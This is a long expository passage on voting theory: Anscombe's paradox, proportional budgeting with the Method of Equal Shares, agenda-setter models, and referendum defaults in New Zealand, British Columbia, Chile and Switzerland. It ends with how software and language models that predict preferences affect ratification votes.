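The rule is useful when only the totals for each issue are available, as in a set of referendums held on the same day. Anyone can calculate the average majority from those totals, even though they don't show which voters lost on most issues. A group that has every member's complete ballot doesn't need the rule, because it can count the package's supporters directly.

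Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé found two other conditions that prevent the paradox. The first is that voters are fairly similar. With enough issues, the paradox cannot occur if no two voters disagree on more than about 41% of them. The second, which they call single-switch, is that the issues can be ordered from left to right, after rewording some as their negations, so that each voter approves an unbroken run of issues starting from one end. When this condition holds, the issue-wise majority is a Condorcet winner. Baharav and colleagues give a fast test for it, but note that random ballots become very unlikely to meet it as the numbers of voters and issues grow.

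### How much a repair costs

If the issue-wise majority fails, the group can look for the closest package that passes. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) measures in two ways how much the group loses by requiring a package that passes.

The first measure is the number of issues on which the package follows the majority. With t issues, some package with majority support always follows the majority on at least (t+1)/2 of them, rounded up. No higher number can be guaranteed. Suppose there are seven issues and 13 voters. Six voters want + on every issue, and the other seven want + on only one issue each, a different one for each voter. Every issue then has a 7 to 6 majority for +. But the seven single-issue voters reject any package with five or more pluses, because each of them agrees with at most three of its parts. A package with four pluses passes by 10 to 3,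 so the group has to go against the majority on three of the seven issues.

Each of those majorities was only one vote wide, so this is a smaller loss than it sounds. The second measure takes the margins into account by counting how often a voter's opinion on an issue matches the package. In the 13-voter example, the issue-wise majority has 49 matches and the repaired package has 46, or 94% as many.

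The two measures can recommend different repairs. Fritsch and Wattenhofer give an example with nine voters and seven topics:

| Number of voters | Opinions |
|---|---|
| 4 | Y Y Y Y Y Y Y |
| 1 | Y Y Y N N N N |
| 2 | N N N Y Y N N |
| 2 | N N N N N Y Y |

The package with yes on every topic has 39 matches but loses by 5 to 4. Changing only the last topic to no gives a package with 36 matches that passes by 5 to 4. Changing only the first two topics to no gives a package with 37 matches that passes by 8 to 1. This last package departs from the majority on one more topic than the other repair, but it has more matches and much broader support.

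For three issues, Fritsch and Wattenhofer prove that some package with majority support always has at least five-sixths as many matches as the issue-wise majority. The ratio is slightly higher in the five-voter example, with 8 matches against 9. Larger versions of that example approach five-sixths. With ten copies of each of the first three voters and 29 voters who want + on every issue, there are 98 matches against 117, or 84%. With more than about 1,000 issues, no guarantee can exceed roughly 79%. The guarantee they established is within 11 percentage points of the best possible.

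### Why a close enough package always exists

A simple argument almost proves the first result. Anyone who opposes a package supports its opposite, so at least one of the two has no more opponents than supporters and survives the vote. With seven issues, if a package departs from the majority on three, its opposite departs on the other four, so four changes are always enough.

The remaining step, from four changes to three, is much harder. In general, Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved that (t−1)/2 changes, rounded down, are always enough, but they counted a voter who agrees with exactly half of a package as a supporter. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove the same bound with such voters abstaining, and show that the package wins outright unless the voters are evenly divided on every issue.

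Their proof compares two scores. Write + for the majority's side of each issue, and consider all the packages with more pluses than minuses. A package's lead is the number of its pluses minus the number of its minuses. The first score, X, adds up every voter's agreements with the package and subtracts their disagreements. The second score, Y, is the lead multiplied by the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. For the five voters, the scores are:

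| Package | Lead | X | Vote | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+,+,+) | 3 | 3 | 2–3 | −3 |
| (+,+,−) | 1 | 1 | 4–1 | 3 |
| (+,−,+) | 1 | 1 | 4–1 | 3 |
| (−,+,+) | 1 | 1 | 4–1 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.5 | | 1.5 |

The two averages are always equal. The rest of the proof is short:

1. The average of X can't be negative, because the packages lean towards + and so do the voters' opinions.
2. The average of Y can't be negative either, so at least one package has a Y of zero or more.
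3. Every lead is positive, so this package has at least as many supporters as opponents. It also has more pluses than minuses, which means that it changes fewer than half of the majority's decisions.

The averages are equal because each voter contributes the same amount to both. In each package a voter supports, reversing every issue on which the voter wants − swaps two positive numbers, the package's lead and the voter's agreements minus disagreements. The reversal only rearranges the set of supported packages, so the two numbers have the same total across the set. For the packages the voter opposes, reversing the issues on which the voter wants + swaps the numbers and changes both signs, so one total is minus the other. Y subtracts the lead for each opponent, so the voter's contributions are again equal. Packages that leave the voter undecided add nothing to either average.

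### Finding the package

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer turn this proof into two practical methods. The first, for an odd number of issues, draws one random package for each possible number of pluses above half, checks whether any of them wins, and repeats if none does. If every issue has a clear majority, the expected number of rounds grows no faster than n√t, for n voters and t issues.

The second method is deterministic and works for any number of issues. It first finds a number of pluses for which packages have, on average, at least as many supporters as opponents. It then goes through the issues one by one. For each issue, it calculates the average of supporters minus opponents over the packages still possible under + and under −, and keeps a choice for which that average is zero or above. After the last issue, only one package remains, and it survives the vote.

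Neither method necessarily finds the package with the fewest changes. Deciding whether a particular set of ballots allows even one change fewer than the guarantee is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This matters little to a committee with ten issues, because a computer can check all 1,024 packages, but with 60 issues there are more than a billion billion packages to check.

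Searching for a compromise one amendment at a time can fail even in a tiny group. Suppose three voters want (+,+,−), (−,+,+) and (+,−,+). The issue-wise majority, (+,+,+), passes 3 to 0. Changing any one issue makes the package fail 2 to 1, but changing any two makes it pass 2 to 1. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer show that the same alternation can occur with any odd number of issues. A negotiator who tried only single changes would see each one fail and might wrongly conclude that no compromise could pass.

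All these results assume that voters give every issue equal importance and accept a package when they agree with more than half of it. Some voters may require more agreement than that. In the first example, the four supporters of (+,+,−) each agree with exactly two of its three parts, so the repair fails if two of them insist on all three.

### Issues of unequal importance

Baharav and colleagues drop the assumption that all issues are equally important. They first give each issue a weight that is the same for all voters, with the weights summing to 1. A voter supports a package if the issues on which they agree with it carry more than half of the weight. The guarantee still holds: there is always a package that agrees with the majority on issues carrying more than half of the weight and has no more opponents than supporters.

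When voters weight the issues differently, the guarantee fails. Suppose a town votes on a road and a park. Everyone wants the park. The road has 49 supporters, who give it 90% of their weight, and 51 opponents, who give it 60%. Baharav and colleagues define the majority on an issue by weight, so the road wins by 44.1 to 30.6 and the issue-wise majority is to build both. But the 51 opponents care more about the road than about the park, so they vote down any package that includes it. Only packages without the road pass, and these all depart from the issue-wise majority on an issue that carries about 75% of the average voter's weight.

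This is the 51/49 conflict from score voting in a new form. A side that wins the weighted count because it cares more can still lose the final vote to a side with more people. If the town weighted all votes equally on each issue instead, it would reject the road at the first stage and only the park would pass.

How far a package may have to depart from the weighted majority to survive the vote depends on the weight of the most important issue. If no issue has more than 10% of the average weight, there is always a package that survives and departs from the weighted majority on at most 55% of the weight. If one issue dominates, the departure can come close to 100%. The rule of three-fourths still holds with either kind of weight.

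### Dividing a budget

In Anscombe's paradox, different people make up the majority on each issue. A budget vote can have the opposite problem, where the same majority wins on every project.

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Most cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out, which researchers call the greedy method. Electowiki's *Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with 20 projects and enough money for ten. If 51% of residents support ten red projects and 49% support ten blue ones, the greedy method funds all ten red projects. The Method of Equal Shares, a proportional rule, funds five of each.

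The method's website sets out the procedure in *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Remove any project whose supporters can't pay for it with the money they have left.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most votes. Voters who have spent everything don't count, and voters who can't afford an equal share of the cost count as a fraction of a vote.
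4. Charge the cost to the project's supporters as equally as possible, and go back to step 2.

Suppose 100 voters share a budget of €10,000, and each project costs €1,000. Every voter starts with €100. The 51 red voters have €5,100 and can buy five projects. The 49 blue voters have €4,900 and can buy only four, which leaves €1,000 of the total budget unspent. The code then raises everyone's share by one euro at a time, a step called "Add1" completion. At €103 each, the blue voters can afford a fifth project and the red voters still can't afford a sixth, so each group gets five projects.

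A ratification vote can take away the minority's five projects, depending on which challenger the proportional list faces. If the challenger is the greedy list, which is all red, the 51 red voters choose between ten projects they like and five. If they vote for what they prefer, the greedy list wins by 51 to 49. No repair to the proportional list can prevent this, because any list with fewer than ten red projects loses to the all-red list by the same margin. If the challenger is to fund nothing, the proportional list passes unanimously.

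The all-red list also has the higher total satisfaction, with 510 points to the proportional list's 500, counting one point each time a voter gets a project they voted for. The utilitarian case for the proportional list therefore needs a further assumption, such as that a sixth project means less to someone who already has five than a first project means to someone who has none.

Data from real budgets show a similar trade-off. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, compared the two methods on 35 budgets and found that Equal Shares did better on every fairness measure studied, with a small loss in total satisfaction. In a simulation with votes from Warsaw, *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* finds that under Equal Shares, the average voter would see significantly more of their chosen projects funded than in the actual result, and a larger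 share of voters would get at least one. But slightly less money would go to the average voter's chosen projects. The result of a majority vote between the two lists would depend on how many voters prefer each one, which these averages don't show.

### The comparison step

The published code for Equal Shares has an optional "comparison step". *How to compute the results?*, the website's guide to running the count, includes it among the settings of a code generator, and the program shown has it set to "None". The guide does not define the step, but its name and its place in the settings suggest that the software also computes a second result, probably the greedy one, and keeps the better one. If "better" means preferred by more voters, the step is an automatic majority comparison, and would replace the proportional list with the all-red one in the 51/49 example.

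One Polish municipality, Świecie (population 32,800), has adopted the step. *Świecie 2023* lists it among the rules the municipality used in September 2023 to divide 1,070,000 złoty. The 2,553 valid voters funded 17 of the 22 projects. It is unclear whether the comparison changed the result. Another rule required a project's share of voters to be at least a third of its share of the budget. This rule excluded a project that cost 48.2% of the budget, because it needed votes from about 16% of voters and received them from 14.7%.

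*Election Results*, the website's list of places that have used the method, also includes Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland. Wieliczka was first, in April 2023, with 6,586 voters and a budget of about 151 złoty per voter. *zielony milion* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares the outcome with what the usual method would have produced. It reports that Equal Shares greatly reduced the share of voters with no influence on the result and kept projects in the south of the municipality from being shut out. A majority vote between the two outcomes could have reversed these gains if most voters had preferred the one from the usual method.

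Any such comparison needs a measure of how much each voter likes a list, because approval ballots don't rank whole lists. The website's own examples show how much depends on this. Eleven voters have €1,100 to spend:

| Project | Cost | Votes, first example | Votes, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 | 6 |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 | 7 |
| Park | €250 | 5 | 5 |
| Playground | €200 | 4 | 4 |
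| Children's library | €100 | 3 | 3 |

In both examples the greedy method funds the bike path and the gym, and four voters get nothing. In the first example, Equal Shares funds the bike path, the playground and the library, so everyone gets something. But the six voters who wanted both the bike path and the gym prefer the greedy list, so it beats the Equal Shares list by 6 to 4, with one voter indifferent.

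In the second example, one voter has switched from the bike path to the gym, and Equal Shares funds the gym, the park and the playground. If voters judge a list by how much money goes to projects they chose, six of the eleven prefer the greedy list and it wins again. If they judge it by how many of their chosen projects it funds, the Equal Shares list wins, because some supporters of the bike path also wanted the park and now get two projects under either list. The software would have to assume one of these measures, while people in a real second vote could decide for themselves which list they prefer.

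### Would majorities override a proportional result?

The all-red list wins by 51 to 49 if everyone votes for the list with more of their own projects, but some evidence suggests that people also care about how evenly a city divides the money. In a behavioural experiment by Yang and colleagues, voters consistently found the outcomes of Equal Shares fairer than those of the greedy method.

In the 51/49 case, the proportional list survives if just two of the 51 act on that view. With a 60–40 split, 11 of the 60 would have to vote against their own side's list and give up projects they wanted, and with a 70–30 split, 21 of the 70 would. A sense of fairness is therefore most likely to protect large minorities.

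It is also easier to call an outcome fair than to vote for it when the other list contains five more projects in one's own neighbourhood. The experiment measured judgements of fairness, so it can't show how many people would accept that loss. A city that uses Equal Shares could find out by asking residents, after the count, which list they would choose. It could then compare the answers of those who would gain from the greedy list with everyone else's.

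## What happens when voters say no

The proportional budget list wins unanimously against funding nothing, but loses to the all-red list. The two votes differ only in the default option, which takes effect if voters reject the proposal.

Likewise, in the 51/49 electorate, a vote to confirm B fails if A is the default, and passes unanimously if everyone rates the default at 0. A large majority for a proposal may therefore mean only that the default was very bad.

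### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one body, the agenda setter, decides what goes on the ballot. In the paper's main case, the agenda setter is a public agency or school board that wants the largest budget it can get. It proposes a level of spending, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

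A simple version of the model puts spending on a line. Suppose the status quo is 0, the median voter wants 1, and each voter prefers whichever level is closer to their own favourite. If the setter proposes 1.6, everyone whose favourite lies above the midpoint, 0.8, votes yes. That includes the median voter and everyone who wants more than the median voter, so the proposal passes. Any proposal between 0 and 2 passes for the same reason. In general, if the status quo q is below the median voter's favourite m, a proposal x above q passes when

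x < 2m − q.

With the status quo at 0.8, only proposals between 0.8 and 1.2 pass, so a setter who wants to spend as much as possible gets only about 1.2, compared with almost 2 when the status quo is 0. If the status quo is 1 or higher, the setter can't raise spending.

Voters can approve a spending level that none of them wants. Suppose three residents' favourite levels are 0.8, 1 and 1.2. If the status quo is 0, a proposal of 1.9 passes by 2 to 1, although all three would rather spend 1.2.

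Romer and Rosenthal make the same point with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The old bridge must be demolished to build the new one, so its quality shouldn't affect the best size for the new one. But the worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend. The example also shows that the median voter doesn't always decide the result. When voters' preferences are less regular than distances on a line, a different voter can be decisive at each level of the status quo.

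Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them. If a school board needs approval for every dollar, the status quo is 0 and the board can get almost 2. If it may spend 0.8 without a vote, it can get only 1.2, which is much closer to what the median voter wants. For this reason, Romer and Rosenthal expected zero-base budgeting, in which an agency has to justify a programme's whole budget afresh, to strengthen agencies whenever nobody wants the programme to end.

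The 1978 paper also proposes a test but does not report any results from it. School boards in Oregon could spend a certain amount each year without a vote, based on what the district had spent in 1916. If boards behave like the setter in the model, districts with a high 1916 figure should now spend less than similar districts with a low one. If the median voter always got their way, the 1916 figure would make no difference.

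The model assumes that everyone votes, that the setter knows what voters want, and that the group votes only once. A setter who is unsure of the median voter's favourite has a reason to ask for less, because if voters reject the proposal, the setter gets only the default. Voters have a reason to say no if they expect a better offer to follow. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that control of the agenda alone can sometimes determine what a group decides, but leaves open how far this power extends.

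### A better challenger

The count that produces the proposal in a ratification vote has no preference for a larger budget, but people who can influence the count have as much latitude as a setter, and so would software that made the proposal. Suppose a group sets its budget by averaging the amounts that members name. The median member wants 1, but a few members name very high figures and raise the average to 1.9. If the alternative is a status quo of 0, the group confirms 1.9, because it is closer than 0 to what the median member wants. The vote stops the exaggeration only if the average reaches 2 or more.

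On this line, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, 1. If it is the challenger, every other proposal loses to it. Setting the aggregated winner against the Condorcet winner therefore protects a group much better than setting it against a poor status quo. However, the organisers still have to identify the Condorcet winner from ballots that voters may have filled in strategically.

The alternative is to change who makes proposals. Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, describes a procedure in which each member of a group chooses either to make a proposal or to vote, and can't do both:

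- If one member proposes, the group adopts that proposal without a vote.
- If two members propose, the others vote between the two proposals.
- If more than two propose, a random draw picks two of the proposals for the vote.
- If nobody proposes, the group adopts the favourite option of a randomly chosen member.

Suppose that all members have a favourite point on a line and know each other's favourites. With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes, and the group adopts that member's favourite. A member further to the left gains nothing by proposing a rival point on the left, because everyone to the right of the median would vote against it. The median member has no reason to stay silent, because the group would then adopt a randomly chosen member's favourite. The procedure depends on that default, since a median member who was happy with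 it would not need to propose anything.

With an even number of members, the procedure can have a bad equilibrium in which the group ends up with one of two extremes. In Gersbach's example, four members have favourites at −4, −3, 3 and 4. The two at the ends propose their own favourites, the two moderates vote, and a coin toss breaks the tie. If the member at −4 chose to vote instead, 4 would be the only proposal and would win automatically. If the member at −3 made a proposal on the left, the member at 3 would be the only remaining voter, and the proposal at 4 would win two draws out of three. The same applies in reverse to the two members on the right, so no member can do better by changing their choice.

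Gersbach's remedy is to add an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even and put the proposals against each other in turn until one is left. Under the model's assumptions, the median member's proposal is then the only equilibrium. But Gersbach knows of no real procedure that works this way, and people in a large group would rarely know who the median member is. The idea seems best suited to small committees whose members know each other's views on a single issue.

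### How many votes a proposal needs

The approval rule also affects how much room a proposer has. Suppose 20 of 100 members support a proposal, 15 oppose it and 65 do nothing:

| Approval rule | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More votes for than against | Passes, 20 to 15 |
| Supermajority | At least 60% of the votes cast | Fails with 57% |
| Turnout quorum | A majority, with at least 40 people voting | Fails with 35 voters |
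| Adoption unless vetoed | Fewer than 20 objections | Passes with 15 objections |

A supermajority requirement reduces what a setter can get. If voters' favourites are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the status quo is 0, a setter who needs a simple majority can get almost 2. With a 60% requirement, the setter can get at most 1.6, and with 75%, at most 1, which is the median voter's favourite. But the requirement also protects a status quo that most voters would like to change. At 60%, no proposal can replace a status quo between 0.8 and 1.2.

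The same trade-off appears in average ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 60% requirement means that adopting a proposal can lower the average by at most 0.4, down from almost 0.5, but rejecting one can leave the average almost 0.6 lower than adopting it would. That larger loss occurs when just under 60% of the voters have everything to gain and the rest are almost indifferent. The case for a supermajority is therefore strongest when a bad change would be harder to undo than a missed opportunity.

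A turnout quorum gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Suppose the quorum is 40 voters, with 30 supporters and 20 opponents. If everyone with an opinion votes, the proposal passes by 30 to 20. If 11 opponents stay at home, only 39 people vote and the proposal fails. Opponents can win by boycotting the vote whenever the supporters alone can't reach the quorum. Italy, for example, requires more than half of eligible voters to take part in a referendum to repeal a law, and opponents of such referendums have urged people to abstain.

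A boycott also weakens the secret ballot, because anyone who votes looks like a supporter. A group can avoid both problems by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout. The 30 supporters would still fall short of a minimum of 40, but their opponents would gain nothing by staying away.

Adoption unless vetoed reverses the default by counting silence as consent. Some blockchain organisations use this rule for routine decisions so that they don't have to ask thousands of people to approve every payment. These organisations hold shared funds on a public digital ledger and usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so a member with enough tokens may be able to block a decision alone.

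How well the rule protects members depends on how closely they follow the proposals. In the earlier example, members' favourites are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2, and the status quo is 0. If objections from 10% of members block a proposal and everyone who dislikes it objects, only proposals below 0.4 pass. If only one in five of those who dislike it notices and objects, any proposal below 2 passes, which is as much as a setter could get from a simple majority with full turnout.

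### New Zealand's two votes on its flag

In 2015 and 2016, New Zealand held two postal referendums on changing its flag. In the first, according to the Electoral Commission's *2015 and 2016 Referendums on the New Zealand Flag Overview*, voters ranked five new designs by which they would prefer if the flag changed. The current flag wasn't among the options. The second, binding referendum put the winning design against the current flag.

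The official count in the Electoral Commission's *First Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2015) is another case of two rules picking different winners from the same ballots:

| Design | First preferences | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Silver Fern (red, white and blue) | 580,241 | 655,466 |
| Silver Fern (black, white and blue) | 559,587 | 670,790 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | – |
| Silver Fern (black and white) | 78,925 | – |
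| Koru | 52,710 | – |

The red, white and blue fern had the most first preferences. But the Commission eliminated the weakest designs one at a time and passed their votes to voters' next choices, and the black, white and blue fern won by 15,324 votes. Kyle Lockwood designed both.

In March 2016 the current flag beat Lockwood's design by 1,208,702 votes to 921,876, or 56.6% to 43.2%, according to the Electoral Commission's *Official result of the second referendum on the New Zealand flag* (2016). Turnout was 67.78%, compared with the 48.78% that RNZ, the national broadcaster, reported for the first vote. Unlike in most of the American runoffs discussed earlier, more people voted in the second referendum than in the first, probably because many people who wanted to keep the flag saw little point in choosing a replacement.

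Some supporters of the current flag may have taken part in the first vote without choosing a design. Almost 10% of ballots in that vote were informal, meaning they showed no clear first preference, compared with only 0.24% in the second. Leaving the paper blank was one of the few ways to object in the first vote. Other supporters of the current flag could have ranked the weakest design first, hoping for an easier opponent in the second vote.

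The result shows that a design can win a careful first count and still lose to the default, but it leaves open whether another design could have won. In RNZ's *Kiwis have their say flag's here to stay*, Green Party co-leader Metiria Turei claimed that many supporters of change had voted for the current flag because the prime minister's interference had denied them a proper choice. But Milne (2015) notes in *Who wants to change the flag?* that polls throughout 2015 had found 60% to 70% in favour of keeping the current flag. Testing Turei's claim would have required a survey that asked people to rank all six flags together.

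Party loyalty affected opinions too. Prime Minister John Key of the National Party campaigned for a new flag, and the Labour Party opposed him. In *If They Say “Yes,” We Say “No”*, Satherley and colleagues compared how about 6,800 New Zealanders felt about changing the flag in 2013, before Key proposed it, with how they felt in 2016. National supporters were more likely to have shifted towards the change, and Labour supporters to have turned against it. The NZ Herald reports that 30.5% of National voters and 27.5% of Labour voters had moved towards their leader's position. These shifts partly cancelled each other out, so it is unclear whether they changed the result.

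### British Columbia's 60% threshold

In 2004 the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, made up of randomly chosen residents of the Canadian province of British Columbia, recommended that provincial elections use a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. The assembly's *Final Report* prints the full ballot question, which asked voters whether to adopt this system, yes or no. If the proposal failed, the province would keep its existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat.

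The law made the result binding only if at least 60% of valid votes were in favour and the proposal won a majority in at least 48 of the 79 electoral districts. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) shows that in the vote on 17 May 2005, the proposal won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69% of the total vote, so it failed.

Under a 60% threshold, a proposal needs three votes in favour for every two against, so each vote against counts as much as one and a half votes in favour. The province's proposed new voting system would have passed if about one in 18 opponents had changed sides. It would also have passed under a simple majority rule.

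Support fell to 39.1% when the province voted again in 2009, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2005 2009 2018 electoral referenda*. In 2018 voters had a broader choice, between the existing system and proportional representation. The existing system won with 61.3% of the vote on a turnout of 42.6%, according to CFAX 1070's *BC voters reject proposal to switch to proportional representation system*.

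Defenders of the threshold could cite these later votes as evidence that it prevented a change whose support didn't last, although the votes followed different campaigns, and people might have grown used to the new system if the province had adopted it in 2005. The 2005 result doesn't show how many people preferred the assembly's system to other possible reforms, since none were on the ballot.

### Chile's two rejected constitutions

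Chile shows that the default can be hard to identify. In 2020 almost 80% of voters supported drafting a new constitution, according to OnCuba News' *Chile rechaza propuesta de nueva Constitución con el 61,86% de los votos* (2022). An elected convention wrote one, and voters decided on it in September 2022. If they rejected it, the existing constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, would remain in force.

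Critics objected to this default before the vote. A commentary from the Universidad Austral de Chile argued that it contradicted the point of the first referendum, which had asked whether Chileans wanted a new constitution. A bill, *Continuidad del proceso constitucional* (2022), made a similar complaint shortly before the second referendum. In the agenda-setter model, an unpopular default gives drafters room to propose something far from what the median voter wants.

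If the convention relied on that leeway, it overestimated how much it had, because the draft lost heavily. Political parties then agreed to try again. *Memoria 2023* (Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, 2024), the annual report of Chile's electoral tribunal, describes the steps: voters elected a Constitutional Council in May 2023, the council drafted a second text after a commission of experts had done its work, and voters rejected that text too in December.

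| | September 2022 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 4,860,093 (38.14%) | 5,470,025 (44.24%) |
| Against | 7,882,958 (61.86%) | 6,894,287 (55.76%) |

The 2022 figures come from Bravo (2022), in *Plebiscito 2022*, and the preliminary 2023 figures come from Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Servel oficializa cifras preliminares del Plebiscito Constitucional y destaca participación ciudadana* (2023). Low turnout can't explain either result. About 86% of registered voters took part in 2022, and Rimisp's *Análisis Electoral Plebiscito Salida 2023* (2023) gives a provisional turnout of 84.94% for 2023. The 2020 vote is harder to compare because voting was voluntary then but compulsory in 2022 and 2023.

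Chileans could want a new constitution and reject both drafts without contradicting themselves. Suppose constitutions lie on a line from left to right, with the median voter at 0, the existing constitution at 1, the first draft at −1.5 and the second at 1.3. The existing constitution is closer to the median voter than either draft, but any text between −1 and 1 would have defeated it. These positions are only illustrative, but they fit the report in OnCuba News' *Chilenos rechazan otra propuesta de Constitución* (2023) that mostly right-wing parties wrote the second draft.

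Legally, a no vote kept the existing constitution both times, but the practical consequences differed. In 2022 the opposition had committed to continuing the process, so people could vote no in the hope of a better draft. After the 2023 vote, both the government's supporters and the opposition said they wouldn't promote another attempt. Voters who had rejected the first draft because they expected a better one were left with the constitution they had wanted to replace.

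It is unknown how many people voted for that reason, and there were others. When the polling company Ipsos (2023) asked opponents of the second draft for their main reason, 24% said the text removed or endangered existing rights, 19% didn't trust the council to have written a good proposal, and 17% disagreed with articles on subjects that mattered to them. A few days before the vote, more than half of all respondents said they were only somewhat informed. Dislike of President Gabriel Boric's government may have contributed to the defeat in 2022, but it can't explain both results, because the second draft came mainly from his opponents.

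### Switzerland's deciding question

In Switzerland, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on a change to the constitution. Parliament may put its own counter-proposal on the same ballot. Voters then say whether they accept the citizens' initiative, whether they accept the counter-proposal, and which should take effect if both pass. The last of these is called the deciding question.

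Until 1987 voters couldn't say yes to both the initiative and the counter-proposal, which favoured the status quo. Suppose 30 voters prefer the initiative, 30 prefer the counter-proposal, and 40 prefer the status quo. All 60 supporters of change would accept either proposal. If they can each say yes only once, both proposals fail by 70 to 30. If they can say yes to both, both pass by 60 to 40, and the deciding question settles which one takes effect.

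The deciding question also reduces the power of whoever makes the first proposal. With the status quo at 0 and the median voter at 1, an initiative at 1.9 would pass if it were alone on the ballot. Parliament can answer with a counter-proposal at 1.2. Both beat the status quo, and the counter-proposal wins the deciding question because it is closer to the median voter. An initiative committee that expects this has a reason to moderate its proposal.

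The three questions cover every pairwise comparison between the initiative, the counter-proposal and the status quo. If people vote sincerely and one option is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the others head to head, that option wins. But a constitutional change also needs a majority in more than half of the cantons, the Swiss federal states. The deciding question counts both voters and cantons. If voters and cantons favor different proposals, the one with the higher sum of its percentage of the vote and its percentage of the cantons takes effect.

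If there is a majority cycle, a majority can still prefer another option on the ballot to the one that takes effect. Suppose most voters prefer the initiative to the status quo, the status quo to the counter-proposal, and the counter-proposal to the initiative. Only the initiative passes, so it takes effect and the answers to the deciding question don't count, even though most voters prefer the counter-proposal. The ballot also doesn't record how strongly voters feel, so if A and B both passed in the 51/49 electorate, A would win the deciding question.

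## What changes when a machine does the aggregating

In the procedures described so far, people fill in the ballots and write the proposals, even if a computer adds up the votes. Software can also take over those earlier steps. A machine-aggregated recommendation is a collective recommendation that software computes from people's preferences, whether people stated them or the software predicted them.

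Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed projects that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in democratic decisions. They found models summarising what people had submitted, aggregating opinions, representing people by predicting their views, and facilitating discussion. For a ratification vote, it matters most whether the software counts votes, predicts them or writes the proposal, because a later vote corrects some errors better than others:

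| Task | What can go wrong | What a later human vote can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stated votes | A wrong total, or a rule the voters would not have chosen | The choice between two results. A recount is better for a wrong total |
| Predicting votes | Errors that favour one side | A wrong winner, if the better-supported option is on the ballot |
| Writing a proposal | A text that people like less than the software predicted | The adoption of that text, but not the absence of a better one |

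### Counting the votes people cast

Software that only counts ballots doesn't change the redundancy argument, because the ballots already show how a vote between any two options would go if nobody changed their mind. If the program makes a mistake, anyone with the ballots can count them again. A ratification vote is a poor substitute for a recount because it compares only two options, so if a faulty program has already dropped the strongest option, voters can't choose it.

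A vote can still settle which rule the software should follow. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a version of the Method of Equal Shares in which residents vote online, before the count, on how much of the budget should depend on individual votes and how much on "impact fields", and on how much weight each field should have. The software then computes the allocation with these settings. Choosing the settings in advance makes it harder to tailor them to a favourite project, but residents have to commit to them before seeing their effects.

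### Predicting votes that nobody cast

Suppose 1,000 people have to choose between A and B. If they all voted, B would win by 560 to 440. Instead of voting, the group uses a model that predicts each person's preference from other information, such as a survey or an interview. The model's predictions are correct for all of A's supporters, but it wrongly predicts that 15% of B's supporters, or 84 people, prefer A. It therefore recommends A, by 524 to 476. If the group then votes between A and B, it rejects the recommendation by 560 to 440.

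The second vote isn't redundant here because it is the first time anyone has voted.

Not every error changes the winner. If the model misreads a share x of B's supporters and a share y of A's supporters, it recommends A when

560x − 440y > 60.

The 60 is half of B's true lead, since each misread supporter takes one vote from B and gives it to A. Some combinations of errors are harmless:

| B's supporters misread | A's supporters misread | Predicted result, A–B | People predicted correctly | Right winner? |
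|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (15%) | 0 | 524–476 | 91.6% | No |
| 56 (10%) | 0 | 496–504 | 94.4% | Yes |
| 84 (15%) | 66 (15%) | 458–542 | 85.0% | Yes |
| 84 (15%) | 84 (19%) | 440–560 | 83.2% | Yes |

In the second row, the errors all favour A but are too few to overcome B's lead. In the last row, the errors cancel out, so the predicted totals are exactly right even though the model is wrong about 168 people. The model in the top row is right about more people, yet it picks the wrong winner. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a recommendation is safe. The group also needs to know which option the errors favour and how close the result is.

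Errors at the same rate on both sides are fairly harmless, but if there are many of them, chance can still change the result. If the model has a 40% chance of misreading each person, B's expected lead shrinks to 512 against 488, and A comes out ahead about one time in five.

If the predictions were perfect, a vote could not improve the choice of winner, but some people would still object to skipping it. Lazar and Manuali argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and that language models should not automate them. On this view, a group that skips the vote still loses something. They would keep these models out of formal decisions and use them to improve public discussion.

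### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and on a busy day each handles more than 100. Partly because they tended to choose recipients they had dealt with recently, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity on a system in which models of the people involved vote on where each donation should go.

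The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty rate, time since the last donation and several other factors. From these answers, software estimated how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose whether those rules or the software's model represented them better. Ten chose the software's model.

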